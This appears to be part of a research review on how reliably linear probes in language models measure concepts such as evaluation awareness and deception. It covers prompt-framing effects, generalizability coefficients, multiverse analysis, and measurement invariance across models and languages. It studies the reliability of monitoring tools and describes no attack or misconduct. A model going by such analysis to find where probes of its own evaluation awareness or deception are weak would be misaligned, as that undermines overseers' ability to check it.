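Noël tested how much evaluation-awareness scores depend on the prompts used to build the direction. A difference-of-means direction needs prompts framed as evaluation and prompts framed as deployment, but the method doesn't specify their wording. Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings, put identical task texts inside them, and built a direction from each of the 36 pairs. The test texts, pooling rule and layer rule stayed the same. Each score is again the best layer's distance from an AUROC of 0.5.

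The table shows three of the 36 pairs on four sizes of Qwen2.5. All three use the same evaluation framing, which describes human supervisors watching a trial. The correlation is between the score and the logarithm of the parameter count.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
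| A model behind a production service | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who happened to write the agent framing would report that evaluation awareness grows with model size, while one who wrote the chat framing would report that it shrinks. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

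Chaudhary and colleagues published a positive trend and Manek a negative one, and both correlations fall within the range of Noël's 36. Noël concludes that the two studies disagree because of their prompts. Noël's experiment shows that prompts could cause such a disagreement, but the two studies also tested different models, sharing only the Gemma and Llama families, in different generations.

Four models are very few for a correlation, so reversals of sign are weak evidence by themselves. If every trend were random and equally likely to go up or down, there would still be an 83% chance of finding both signs under all six evaluation framings, as Noël did. A better test is whether a pair's trend reappears on different test texts. When Noël split the texts into halves, the 36 slopes from one half correlated 0.78 with those from the other, or 0.87 after correcting for the smaller number of texts.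 The trends are therefore stable across texts for these four models and framings, but four other models might give different trends under the same framings.

### The model's share of the variance

In Noël's main analysis of the four Qwen2.5 models, differences between models account for 0.8% of the variance in scores. With one framing pair and one block of items, the coefficient is 0.018 for ranking the models and 0.014 for reporting a level. Researchers often aim for 0.80.

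Most of the problem is that the framings rank the models differently. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings agree and close to 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.066 across the 36 pairs. The median W was 0.740 in simulated experiments of the same shape with real differences between the models.

The model-by-framing component was 13.4 times the model-by-item component. With a single framing pair, an unlimited number of items would raise the coefficient only to 0.021. With the experiment's items, an unlimited number of framings would raise it to 0.541. Adding framings therefore helps more than adding items, but reaching 0.80 would require more of both.

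The number of framings needed depends heavily on how much the models really differ. With the variance Noël measured, the formula gives about 190 framing pairs to reach 0.80, even with unlimited items. Noël's own estimate is about 9, which assumes that the models differ as much as their published scores do. Those scores span 0.102, while the models' averages over all 36 pairs span only 0.023. Because variance depends on the square of the spread, this assumption reduces the requirement about twentyfold. The assumption is generous because the published spread includes the effect of the single set of prompts behind it.

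Researchers also have to account for prompt pairs that share framings. Noël's 36 pairs cross six evaluation framings with six deployment framings, so they carry less information than 36 unrelated pairs. Treating them as unrelated gives a coefficient of 0.629 for the full experiment, while accounting for the crossing gives 0.257. When Noël treated the two kinds of framing as separate facets, the number needed rose to 56 evaluation framings.

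### Separating the prompt from the readout

Changing the framing changes the direction w, while the readout statistic is how researchers summarise the scores along a direction. Noël's experiments provide much stronger evidence about the framing than about the readout statistic.

Across ten models from four families, directions built from the same pair of framings on separate halves of the task texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs averaged 0.375, an angle of about 68 degrees. Of the variance in the directions, 27% was common to all framings, 40% was specific to the evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing. Using the last token instead of mean pooling, Noël got 0.984 for the same pair and 0.352 for different pairs. The framing therefore changes the direction under both pooling rules. This comparison doesn't measure how much the choice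 between the two rules changes a model's score.

Agreement within a pair is nearly perfect partly because the experiment used the same framing around every task text. A single text was enough to recover a pair's direction with a similarity of 0.99. In Manek's training data, where the wording varies between questions, the corresponding similarity was 0.14. Adding items may therefore help some probes much more than it helped Noël's.

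The evidence on the readout comes from a different experiment, in which Noël wrote 12 implementations that all fit the published description of the method and added implementation to the analysis as another facet. Implementation was the largest single component, at 27.5% of the variance, but the implementations differed in more than the readout.

| Choice left open by the description | What it changes |
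|---|---|
| Which layers enter the maximum | The readout |
| Whether to drop the start-of-text marker and blank tokens before pooling | The readout, and the direction too, since both use pooled activations |
| Whether to shorten long prompts | The text that the model receives |
| Which characters mark the end of a line | The text that the model receives |

Some of the 27.5% of variance therefore comes from details of text preparation that few people would think to report, rather than from the readout statistic. At one point in the project, saving a file altered its line endings, which changed the sign of one of Noël's main results.

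A main effect of implementation moves all the models' scores together, so it would do little harm if everyone used the same code. But the implementations also ranked the models differently. In this enlarged analysis, the coefficient was 0.526 for conclusions limited to one implementation and 0.041 for conclusions meant to hold across implementations. Two research groups following the same written description could therefore easily rank the same models differently. Publishing the code would let others reproduce a ranking, but the ranking could still depend on an arbitrary choice in the code.

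None of Noël's analyses estimates a separate variance component for the pooling rule. Doing so would require scoring every model under every framing with several pooling rules, while keeping the text preparation and layer rule constant.

### Other model families and the problem of few models

Noël repeated the 36-pair experiment on two more model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2. The coefficients are for a single framing pair and block of items. The Qwen2.5 coefficient is 0.012 here because Noël recalculated it the same way as the others.

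| Family | Models | Range of correlations with size | Share positive | Model's share of variance | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

In all three families, some framings reverse the trend, and the model-by-framing component is larger than the model component. The magnitudes of these effects differ greatly between families, however. On OLMo-2, the score rises with model size for five of the six framing pairs, and about 10 pairs would be enough for a coefficient of 0.80, based on the variance measured in that family.

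These differences between families may be due to chance. Shavelson and Webb call unstable estimates of variance components the theory's Achilles heel. They report simulations, all with at least 25 people, in which estimates of the variance between people had large errors unless there were at least 800 observations. Noël's main analysis has only four models and 576 observations.

Even if researchers knew each model's universe score exactly, the usual 95% confidence interval for a variance estimated from four models would run from about 0.3 to 14 times the estimate. Multiplying Noël's model variance by 14 and leaving the other components alone would raise the coefficient from 0.018 to only about 0.20. The coefficient is therefore imprecise, but the conclusion that one framing is too few to rank these models is fairly safe.

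The same problem arises in studies of behaviour. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested five models on four safety benchmarks, each with four scaffolds (the software through which a model works on a task). The coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

The choice of models also affects the coefficient. Noël obtained a coefficient of 0.00002 with three model families, for comparisons meant to hold across families with one framing pair. Adding a fourth family, SmolLM2, raised it to 0.640. All the SmolLM2 models have fewer than 2 billion parameters, so the apparent difference between families could be a difference in size. Noël therefore doesn't count 0.640 as evidence of reliability. A set of very different models will produce a high coefficient more easily than a set of similar ones, even if the probe is no better.

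### Preferences and feature descriptions

Other measurements of models also depend heavily on the procedure. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) used five prompt formats to ask eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or losing memory between conversations. In one format, the model chose between two outcomes. In another, it said how much of one outcome it would trade for another. The main analysis covered only five models because the other three gave too few usable answers.

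Of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's, 12.4% was stable across formats and 87.6% depended on the format. In simulated data with no effect of format, the format-dependent share was below 36.5% in 95% of cases. A model's ranking of the outcomes, averaged over the five formats, had a reliability coefficient of 0.348. Hung estimates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

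A closer parallel to probes comes from scores for the features of sparse autoencoders. One language model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a description of it. Another model uses the description to predict where the feature will be active, and the accuracy of its predictions is the feature's score. Researchers compare autoencoder designs by these scores. In July 2026, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how much the scores depend on four choices in the procedure:

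- the collection of texts (four collections)
- the random draw of example texts (five draws)
- the model that writes the description (two models)
- the wording of the description (the original and three paraphrases).

They compared these effects with the effect of using three different autoencoder designs. The table gives percentages of variance for Pythia-160M, then for the larger Apertus-8B.

| Score | Collection | Draw | Describing model | Wording | Autoencoder design |
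|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: predicting how strongly the feature is active | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection: picking out texts where it is active | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing: judging whether marked tokens fit the description | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity: whether strongly activating texts fit the description | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

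The design accounts for at most 15%, and usually for 3% or less. The percentages in the paper's text differ somewhat from those in its table, but the design's share is small in both. These shares depend on the options that van der Ben and colleagues included. The collections ranged from web pages to computer code, and more varied autoencoders might have increased the design's share. A feature may also score differently on code and on web pages because it behaves differently there. Such differences in behavior can't explain the effect of the random draw, which should make no difference.

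The percentages leave out differences between individual features, so they don't show how much of a score belongs to the feature. The intraclass correlation measures the share of variance due to stable differences between features. Across random draws of example texts, it was about zero for simulation scores on both models, and 0.18 and 0.07 for detection scores. Across paraphrases, it was between 0.82 and 0.93 for both types of score, so the scores' instability comes mainly from the example texts rather than the wording. For one feature, five draws led to nearly identical descriptions, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

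The mean simulation score can still vary widely between draws when it is averaged over many features. On Pythia-160M, the mean over all features ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. Two papers that each used one draw could therefore report very different averages for the same autoencoder.

### Multiverse analysis

Researchers can't average conclusions that are statements, such as "early layers contribute the most", so multiverse analysis suits these better. Researchers list the defensible options for each choice in an analysis, run every combination, and report how often each conclusion appears. Steegen and colleagues proposed the method for psychology in 2016. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) applies it to computational text analysis, where switching language models could change the estimates.

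*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) used it to test circuit explanations, which identify the parts of a network that carry out a task. The task was for GPT-2 small to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The paper varied seven choices, including how the circuit was found, how components were switched off, how success was measured and the random seed, with all the options taken from published software. It then used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a standard statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, listing the circuit's size and most important layers.

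Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The flip rate is the probability that two of these combinations lead to different statements:

flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of combinations, n is the number that lead to a particular statement, and Σ sums over all statements. If 60 of 100 analyses pointed to early layers and 40 to late layers, the flip rate would be 48%. Mahale found a flip rate of 73.2%. The most common statement, reached by 41.1% of the combinations, described a large circuit mainly in early layers. The second most common, reached by 28.5%, described a small circuit mainly in late layers.

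Standardising the measure of success alone reduced the flip rate most, but it was still 59.4%. Standardising the random seed alone reduced it by only 0.1 percentage points.

Much of the disagreement came from the size of the circuits. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and removed size from the statements, the flip rate fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The circuits therefore contain information about the network, but about a quarter of pairs still disagree on which layers matter most.

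The different-looking circuits succeeded and failed on the same examples barely more often than expected by chance, given their overall accuracy (Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement). This counts against the objection that they may carry out the same computation, since they should then agree on individual examples.

The study covers one small model and one task. The 73.2% also depends on which combinations produced a circuit. Each of the four measures of success should have made up a quarter of the combinations, but one made up 52% of those that produced one.

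We can do the same calculation for a probe using Noël's results. With 21 positive and 15 negative trends, two different framing pairs chosen at random give trends of opposite sign exactly half the time, the same rate as if each sign were decided by a coin toss. This calculation ignores how close some of the correlations are to zero.

Both multiverse analysis and generalizability theory depend on which options count as acceptable. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that no multiverse is the correct one, and that including too many options, or poorly justified ones, can hide a real effect. Generalizability theory usually treats the tested conditions as a random sample from a larger set, but researchers rarely choose test questions or prompts at random. Shavelson and Webb suggest a looser standard, under which a facet counts as random if other acceptable conditions could replace the ones in the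 study. Noël's framings seem to meet this standard, since each plausibly describes a test or ordinary use. If researchers had a good reason to prefer one framing, such as a close match to the tests a developer runs, they could fix it and compare models only under that framing. The result would apply to those tests and not to evaluation awareness in general.

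## Can scores be compared across models and languages?

A score of 1 can reflect different amounts of a concept in two models, or in two languages within one model, even when researchers use the same prompts, texts and readout statistic. Psychologists face the same problem when they compare test scores between countries or age groups. They use the term "measurement invariance" for the property that makes such comparisons possible.

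### What has to be equal

*Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance* (Meredith, 1993) calls a test invariant if people with the same level of an attribute have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. The groups may still differ in their levels of the attribute. For probes, texts take the place of people, and models or languages that of groups.

Researchers usually test invariance with a model of how the construct produces a score:

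score = intercept + loading × construct + error

The intercept is the expected score when the construct is zero. The loading is how much the score rises when the construct rises by one unit, and the error is everything else. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) describes the configural, metric and scalar levels of invariance, and Meredith adds a strict level.

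| Level | What must be the same in every group | What one may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which indicators (separate measures) reflect the construct | No numbers yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Relationships, such as whether a promised reward raises deception more in one model than in another |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average levels of the construct |
| Strict | Also the variance of the errors | Chances of passing a cut-off at a given level of the construct |

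Meredith argues that fair selection of employees or students requires the strict level. If errors vary more in one group, equally qualified people have different chances of passing. The same reasoning applies to a probe that raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold.

### Equal constructs, unequal alarm rates

Suppose a researcher runs the same texts through models A and B. In both, the construct is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the loading is 1 and the error is negligible. The intercept is 0 in A and 0.5 in B. With a threshold of 1, the probe flags the 15.9% of texts in A where the construct exceeds 1, and the 30.9% in B where it exceeds 0.5. The researcher might report that B shows the concept almost twice as often, though the construct is distributed identically in both.

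Several other changes to B would give the same alarm rate.

| Change in model B | Mean of scores | Standard deviation of scores | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 15.9% |
| Construct higher by 0.5 on average | 0.5 | 1 | 30.9% |
| Intercept higher by 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 30.9% |
| Loading of 2 | 0 | 2 | 30.9% |
| Errors with a variance of 3 | 0 | 2 | 30.9% |

Only the higher construct mean is a real difference in how much of the concept the models have. AUROC can't detect a change in intercept or loading, because neither changes the order of B's texts when error is negligible. The full distribution of scores can distinguish a shift from a wider spread, but it can't distinguish a higher intercept from a higher construct mean.

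Padgett (2026), in *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing*, describes this problem for surveys that measure something with a single question. The answers give only two quantities, a location and a spread, but the measurement model has four that could differ between groups. When Indonesians give higher answers to a question about happiness, they may be happier or may tend to choose higher answers. A probe that returns one score per text leaves the same ambiguity.

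### The customary test and its critics

Testing invariance therefore requires several indicators of the same construct, such as deception probes trained on different datasets. Researchers fit the measurement model to all groups at once, first with separate loadings and intercepts for each group, then with equal loadings, then with equal intercepts as well. Each restriction makes the model fit somewhat worse, and researchers have to decide how much worse is acceptable.

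Researchers usually judge fit by the comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how much better a model fits than one in which the indicators are unrelated. It normally lies between 0 and 1. Researchers usually accept a restriction if it lowers the CFI by no more than about 0.01. Leitgöb and colleagues explain that the older chi-square test is often too strict and depends on sample size.

The cut-off is disputed. A much stricter limit of 0.002 performed well in simulations by Meade, Johnson and Braddy in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*. *Validation of the French fear of missing out (FoMO) scale* allows 0.02. Putnick and Bornstein (2016) found in *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting* that studies reporting indices of this kind tended to achieve higher levels of invariance, so the choice of index may affect the conclusion.

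Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023) argue in *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite* that valid group comparisons don't require invariance. *Against the Mainstream* attributes failures of invariance tests to arithmetic, because groups with very different means behave differently near the ends of a bounded answer scale. This objection matters less for raw probe scores, which have no upper or lower limit, than for scores converted to probabilities. *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) objects that the standard test doesn't show why invariance fails. Probe researchers are better placed to find out, since they can change a text's length or format and measure the effect on the score.

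Passing the test is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the test finds only shifts that affect the probes unevenly. Suppose three deception probes have equal loadings, and something unrelated to deception raises all three scores by 0.5 in model B. In the measurement model, the rise will look like an increase in deception, and the intercepts will appear equal. If the rises were 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, the test could detect the shift. Probes that share activations and a pooling rule are likely to share shifts.

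### Separately trained networks share no coordinates

Separately trained networks have no internal equivalent of the shared questions that people in two countries answer in a survey. For example, the three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 produce activations of 2,304, 3,584 and 4,608 numbers (Hollowell, 2026, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*), so a direction from one size can't be applied to another.

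Each network needs its own probe, even when the networks have the same width. In principle, one could rotate all of a network's activations and adjust its weights so that its outputs stay the same. A probe direction from the original network would then point in an arbitrary direction relative to the concept. Networks trained from different random starting points can likewise use different coordinates for similar information.

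The units of the scores are arbitrary as well. If one network's activations are twice as large as another's, its difference-of-means direction is also twice as long, and its scores are four times as large. Researchers can get any loading by rescaling w and any intercept by choosing b, so "equal loadings" has no meaning until they choose a common unit, and that choice can determine the result.

A fine-tuned model is a partial exception because it starts from its base model's coordinates. Researchers can apply the same w and b to both models, but they still have to check whether fine-tuning changed what the direction measures.

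### Substitutes for a common scale

One substitute is to use anchor items, texts that every model scores and that supposedly contain the same amount of the concept for each. With one set of low anchors and one set of high anchors, the rescaled score is

(score − mean of low anchors) / (mean of high anchors − mean of low anchors)

The low anchors now average 0 and the high anchors average 1 in every model. If they average 0 and 2 in model A but 0.5 and 4.5 in model B, a raw score of 1 in A and a raw score of 2.5 in B both become 0.5. This rescaling assumes that the anchors evoke the concept equally in both models, which may be the point in dispute. If larger models recognise obvious tests more clearly, using obvious tests as high anchors would remove that difference from the scores. The alignment method, which Leitgöb and colleagues review, makes the weaker assumption that all but a few indicators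 work alike in all groups.

Another option is to standardise scores within each model by subtracting the model's average score on a reference set of texts and dividing by the standard deviation of its scores on those texts. This assumes that the construct has the same mean and spread on those texts in every model. In the example of models A and B, standardising correctly removes the intercept difference of 0.5, but it would also remove a real difference of 0.5 in the construct. If the reference texts are also the ones being compared, every model's mean is 0 by definition, so comparing the means is uninformative.

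Matching the full distribution of scores doesn't necessarily help either. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) had language models answer personality questions as particular people would, then adjusted the answers to match the distribution of human answers. The adjustment lowered the correlation between the models' answers and those of the people they imitated. None of the comparisons between people and models showed metric invariance, and more than half of the questions had significantly different loadings.

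Researchers can avoid some of these assumptions by comparing changes within each model. Subtracting one text's score from another's cancels the intercept, so only the loadings have to match. Dividing one such change by another cancels the loading too. Klein's measure of nuisance sensitivity is a ratio of this kind, so researchers can compare it between models without a common unit, but it doesn't show which model has more of the target concept.

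A more ambitious approach maps one model's activations onto another's. Researchers run the same inputs through both models and look for the rotation R that brings the paired activations closest together:

choose R to minimise Σ |R·h(A) − h(B)|², then use R·w(A) as the direction in model B

Here h(A) and h(B) are the two models' activations for the same input, usually after subtracting each model's average activation. The method assumes that the models represent information with nearly the same geometry, and that the inputs used to fit R produce activations that cover the part of the space where the concept is represented.

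### Emotion directions across vision-language models

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, tested such mappings on models that process both images and text. They built directions for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in three models. Directions for the same emotion in Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL had a cosine similarity near zero, as unrelated directions would.

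A mapping fitted on 3,000 neutral faces raised the average similarity to 0.70 for directions built from pictures of facial expressions. A mapping fitted on 3,000 general photographs from ImageNet gave 0.47. Neither mapping used the emotion directions or their labels, so the match can't come from fitting to them directly.

The mapped directions also affected behaviour. Xing and colleagues added them to Qwen3-VL's activations while it processed images of faces, and measured the change in the log-probability of the matching emotion word. Qwen3-VL's own directions raised it by 4.96, those mapped using neutral faces by 4.11, and those mapped using ImageNet by 3.33. Unmapped directions had essentially no selective effect. Low similarity between two models' raw directions is therefore poor evidence that the models represent an emotion differently.

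The choice of training material affected the similarities between emotions more than the choice of model did. Xing and colleagues measured how similar the directions for each pair of emotions were, then compared these patterns of similarity across models and training materials. The median correlation was 0.95 between different models with the same material, and 0.66 between different materials with the same model. With one collection of photographs, disgust was closer to happiness and fear was closer to anger, while most other sources paired disgust with anger and fear with surprise.

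These results support something close to configural invariance, since emotions relate to each other in similar ways in each model. They can't show that the models have equal amounts of any emotion. Xing and colleagues subtract the average over the six emotions and give every direction the same length, which removes differences in intercept and scale before they compare the models.

### Emotion directions across model sizes

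Hollowell compared directions for 171 emotions in six Gemma 2 models, a base and a chat-tuned version of each of three sizes. For each of the 15 pairs of models, Hollowell fitted a mapping on four-fifths of the emotions and used it to predict the directions of the rest in the other model. Across all pairs, only one predicted direction was not closest to the correct emotion's actual direction. From the smallest base model to the largest, the median cosine similarity between predicted and actual directions was 0.972.

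The models clearly share an arrangement of emotions, but that arrangement may largely reflect which words appear in which stories. When Hollowell built the two sets of directions from stories on different topics, word counts alone matched about 88% of emotions correctly, without any mapping. Mappings between the models' static token vectors, before any layer had run, also matched every emotion.

Comparing models of different sizes also depends on which layers count as equivalent. Hollowell read each model about two-thirds of the way through, which for the smallest model, with 26 layers, is layer 17.33, rounded to 17. In the base version of that model, the emotions' positions on the second main axis correlated with human ratings of arousal at 0.499 at layer 17 and 0.656 at layer 18. The largest base model's correlation was 0.668, so the apparent gain from size is 0.168 if the smallest model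 is read at layer 17 and 0.012 if it is read at layer 18. Hollowell had planned the layer 18 check and doesn't count the gain as an established result.

A fixed readout can also cover less of the construct in a larger model. The first main axis, which tracks how pleasant an emotion is, accounted for 31.6% of the variance between emotions in the smallest base model and 26.7% in the largest. Its correlation with human ratings was nearly the same in both, at 0.71 and 0.72. A score from this axis alone would therefore measure pleasantness about equally well in both models but capture less of the variation between emotions in the larger one. Size may not be the cause, because Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one and trained the largest from scratch.

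### Different languages in one model

Languages within a single model share coordinates, so researchers can apply one w and b to all of them, and equal intercepts and loadings have a clear meaning. But a change of language can shift the score by itself. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026), linear probes identified which of ten languages a word came from with at least 96% accuracy at every layer of every model. Average activations therefore almost certainly differ between languages. For otherwise equivalent texts, moving from English to Yoruba would shift a mean-pooled score by

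w · (mean Yoruba activation − mean English activation)

The shift between languages is zero only if w is at right angles to the difference. If translation preserves the amount of the concept, subtracting each language's average over translated texts removes the shift.

The pooling rule can also shift scores between languages, because models split some languages into more tokens and a maximum tends to rise with the number of tokens. Gemma 4 E2B splits ten words of English into about 11 tokens and ten words of Yoruba into about 26, so a max-pooled probe could score the Yoruba text higher even if neither text contained the concept.

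*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) tests whether researchers would find the same concept direction again with new texts. Native speakers of English, Hausa and Yoruba wrote pairs of pleased and annoyed messages on 25 topics. Said and colleagues used ten topics to choose a layer, then repeatedly split the other fifteen into two groups and built a difference-of-means direction from each. Agreement is the average cosine similarity between the two directions. The results below are for E2B, the smallest of the three Gemma models they tested.

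| | English | Hausa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, last token | 0.852 | 0.703 | 0.101 |
| Agreement, mean | 0.723 | 0.424 | 0.317 |
| Last token minus mean | 0.129 | 0.279 | −0.216 |
| 95% interval for the difference | 0.089 to 0.168 | 0.092 to 0.466 | −0.483 to 0.052 |
| Probe accuracy, last token | 98.3% | 76.7% | 62.5% |
| Probe accuracy, mean | 94.2% | 73.3% | 69.2% |

The last token gives more reproducible directions than the mean in English and Hausa. In Yoruba the estimate favours the mean, but the interval includes zero, so the reversal isn't established. The Yoruba estimates had opposite signs in the two larger Gemma models, and both intervals include zero. The two pooling rules also used different layers, so these differences don't isolate the effect of pooling.

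The order of the languages is more consistent. When scores were read from the last token, English had the highest agreement and Yoruba the lowest in all 77 usable combinations of model and topic split, although the splits reuse the same messages. The cause is unknown. Yoruba has the most tokens per word, which might explain its low agreement, but the models were also trained on different amounts of text in each language.

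Low agreement between halves of the sample limits any comparison of directions between languages. The usual correction for measurement error converts an agreement of r between halves into a reliability of 2r/(1 + r) for the full sample, which is 0.18 for E2B's last-token direction in Yoruba. Even if Yoruba and English shared a true direction, a perfectly measured English direction would have an expected cosine similarity of only 0.43 with the Yoruba one (the square root of the reliability). Said and colleagues caution that the correction's assumptions may not hold for activations, but a low similarity needn't mean that the languages represent sentiment differently.

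High agreement can also mislead. In AfroLlama, a model for African languages, mean pooling on Yoruba produced directions with an agreement of 0.943 at one layer. The sentiment direction at that layer had an overlap of 0.997 with a direction for text length, so it reflected length almost entirely, even though it was highly reproducible. Said and colleagues excluded layers where this overlap reached 0.15.

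Translated test material may not be a safe basis for comparing scores across languages. Directions built from native Hausa or Yoruba messages had a median similarity of 0.338 with directions from human translations of the English messages, and 0.398 with directions from machine translations. Measurement error accounts for part of this low similarity. For last-token directions from native and machine-translated Hausa in E2B, the similarity was 0.524, while error alone would predict 0.772.

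Differences in measurement quality can also create a false pattern across many languages. In *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026), probe accuracy fell as languages became structurally more distant (correlation −0.74) and was at chance in 4 of 17 languages. Weaker transfer to distant languages could therefore reflect poorer measurement in those languages. The paper also shows that treating language pairs, rather than languages, as independent cases would have turned a null result into one with p = 0.0006.

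A probe may learn the language instead of the concept. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested probes for how well people write in a language they are learning. The probes beat a simple baseline by 0.141 on a measure of agreement with human grades when the texts came from the training collections, but by only 0.043 on other collections. The paper attributes the drop to the probes' reliance on language and topic.

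*Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of bias scores, uses two checks that would also suit probes. One measures how much the score changes under the same procedure within one language, which gives a noise floor for differences between languages. The other tests whether preferences on individual items carry over between languages. For a probe, researchers could compare the score change from translation with the change from paraphrasing, then correlate the scores of translated pairs. A high correlation would show that the probe ranks texts similarly in both languages, but it would not rule out a constant shift in scores between them.

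## When readouts disagree, what decides between them?

Suppose a deception probe gives a long conversation an ordinary score under mean pooling and a very high score under max pooling. At least one of the scores may be contaminated, meaning something other than deception affects it. Or both scores may be right because they measure different constructs. In that case, the mean measures how much the conversation is about deception, and the maximum measures whether any deception occurred in it. A long, otherwise honest conversation with a single lie should then score low under mean pooling and high under max pooling.

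If two readouts are supposed to measure the same construct, a low correlation between them counts against the probe, as it does in Campbell and Fiske's matrix. But a low correlation may be expected if the readouts measure different constructs.

### One concept for each procedure

The two-construct position resembles operationalism, the doctrine that a concept gets its meaning from how people measure it. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) held that a concept is "synonymous with a corresponding set of operations", so two sets of operations give two concepts. His experiments had reached pressures at which every existing gauge broke down, which gave him a practical reason to ask what "pressure" meant there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he allowed scientists to keep one name for two procedures if the results agreed wherever both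 could be used. But he considered this agreement only a practical reason for sharing the name, and remained wary of inferring that the procedures measured one thing.

The standard objection to operationalism is that it multiplies concepts without limit, because each way of measuring defines a new one. *Operationism again* gives the example of length measured by ruler, by triangulation and by radar, which would become three concepts as distinct as length and mass. The philosopher Carl Hempel argued that this would make a simple, unified account of nature impossible. Probes would multiply concepts even faster, because each window length for a rolling mean would define its own kind of deception, and so would each of the infinitely many thresholds for a share of tokens.

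The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that if a measurement procedure defines the concept it measures, every procedure is automatically valid. A deception probe that responded only to text length would then be a perfect measure of deception as the probe defines it.

In the 1950s, psychologists moved to a milder version of Bridgman's view, treating each procedure as a provisional indicator of something that other procedures might also indicate. His original starting point is still useful for probes. He assumed that two procedures measure two things, and wanted evidence before treating them as one. Researchers who call both a mean and a maximum "the deception score" usually start by assuming that both measure the same thing.

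### Predicting the disagreement

Anyone can explain away an awkward result by saying afterwards that the readouts measure different constructs. To make the claim testable, its proponent has to state in advance where the readouts should diverge and where they should agree. For a deception probe read out with mean pooling and with max pooling, the predictions might look like this.

| Change to the text | Mean, as a measure of how much deception there is | Maximum, as a measure of whether any occurs | Result that suggests contamination |
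|---|---|---|---|
| Add 900 neutral tokens to a 100-token text with one lie | Falls to about a tenth | Stays the same | The maximum rises |
| Add more lies like the first | Rises | Stays the same | The mean stays the same |
| Remove the only lie | Falls slightly | Falls to the level of honest texts | The maximum stays high |
| Change only a nuisance, such as technical vocabulary | Stays the same | Stays the same | Either one moves |

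If the two readouts disagree because one measures how much deception a text contains and the other measures whether it contains any, they should agree on short texts that are deceptive throughout or honest throughout, where the two quantities coincide. If they rank even those texts differently by more than noise would explain, this distinction can't explain the difference.

Both positions can be partly right. A maximum may measure whether a concept occurs in a text and still fail the first test, because it tends to rise with text length. Anyone using it would then have to correct for length, but would not have to make it agree with the mean.

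Hazenoot and colleagues' results fit the two-construct position fairly well. The pooling rule that best detected a topic in single sentences was rarely the best at tracking how many sentences in a paragraph were about that topic. These results don't show that all differences between pooling rules can be explained this way.

### Comparing readouts with the facts

When two readouts are supposed to measure the same thing, researchers can compare both with a criterion that neither helped to produce. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) does this with statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", whose truth anyone can check. Laubrock trained one truth probe on negated statements like this and another on plain ones ("The city of Bokaro is in India"), then tested both on negated statements. The models also answered "True" or "False" themselves. The table shows Laubrock's results,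 converted to AUROC, before and after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

| Model | Probe trained on negated statements | Probe trained on plain statements | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, before | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B, after | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, before | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, after | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

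Before fine-tuning, the two truth probes almost completely contradict each other, and comparing their outputs with the facts shows which one is wrong. The probe trained on plain statements appears to ignore the word "not" and detect whether the city and the country belong together.

Choosing the probe that best matched Apertus's own answers before fine-tuning would have led to the wrong one, because those answers were also usually the wrong way round. The answers show whether information reaches the output, but not whether a probe reads it correctly.

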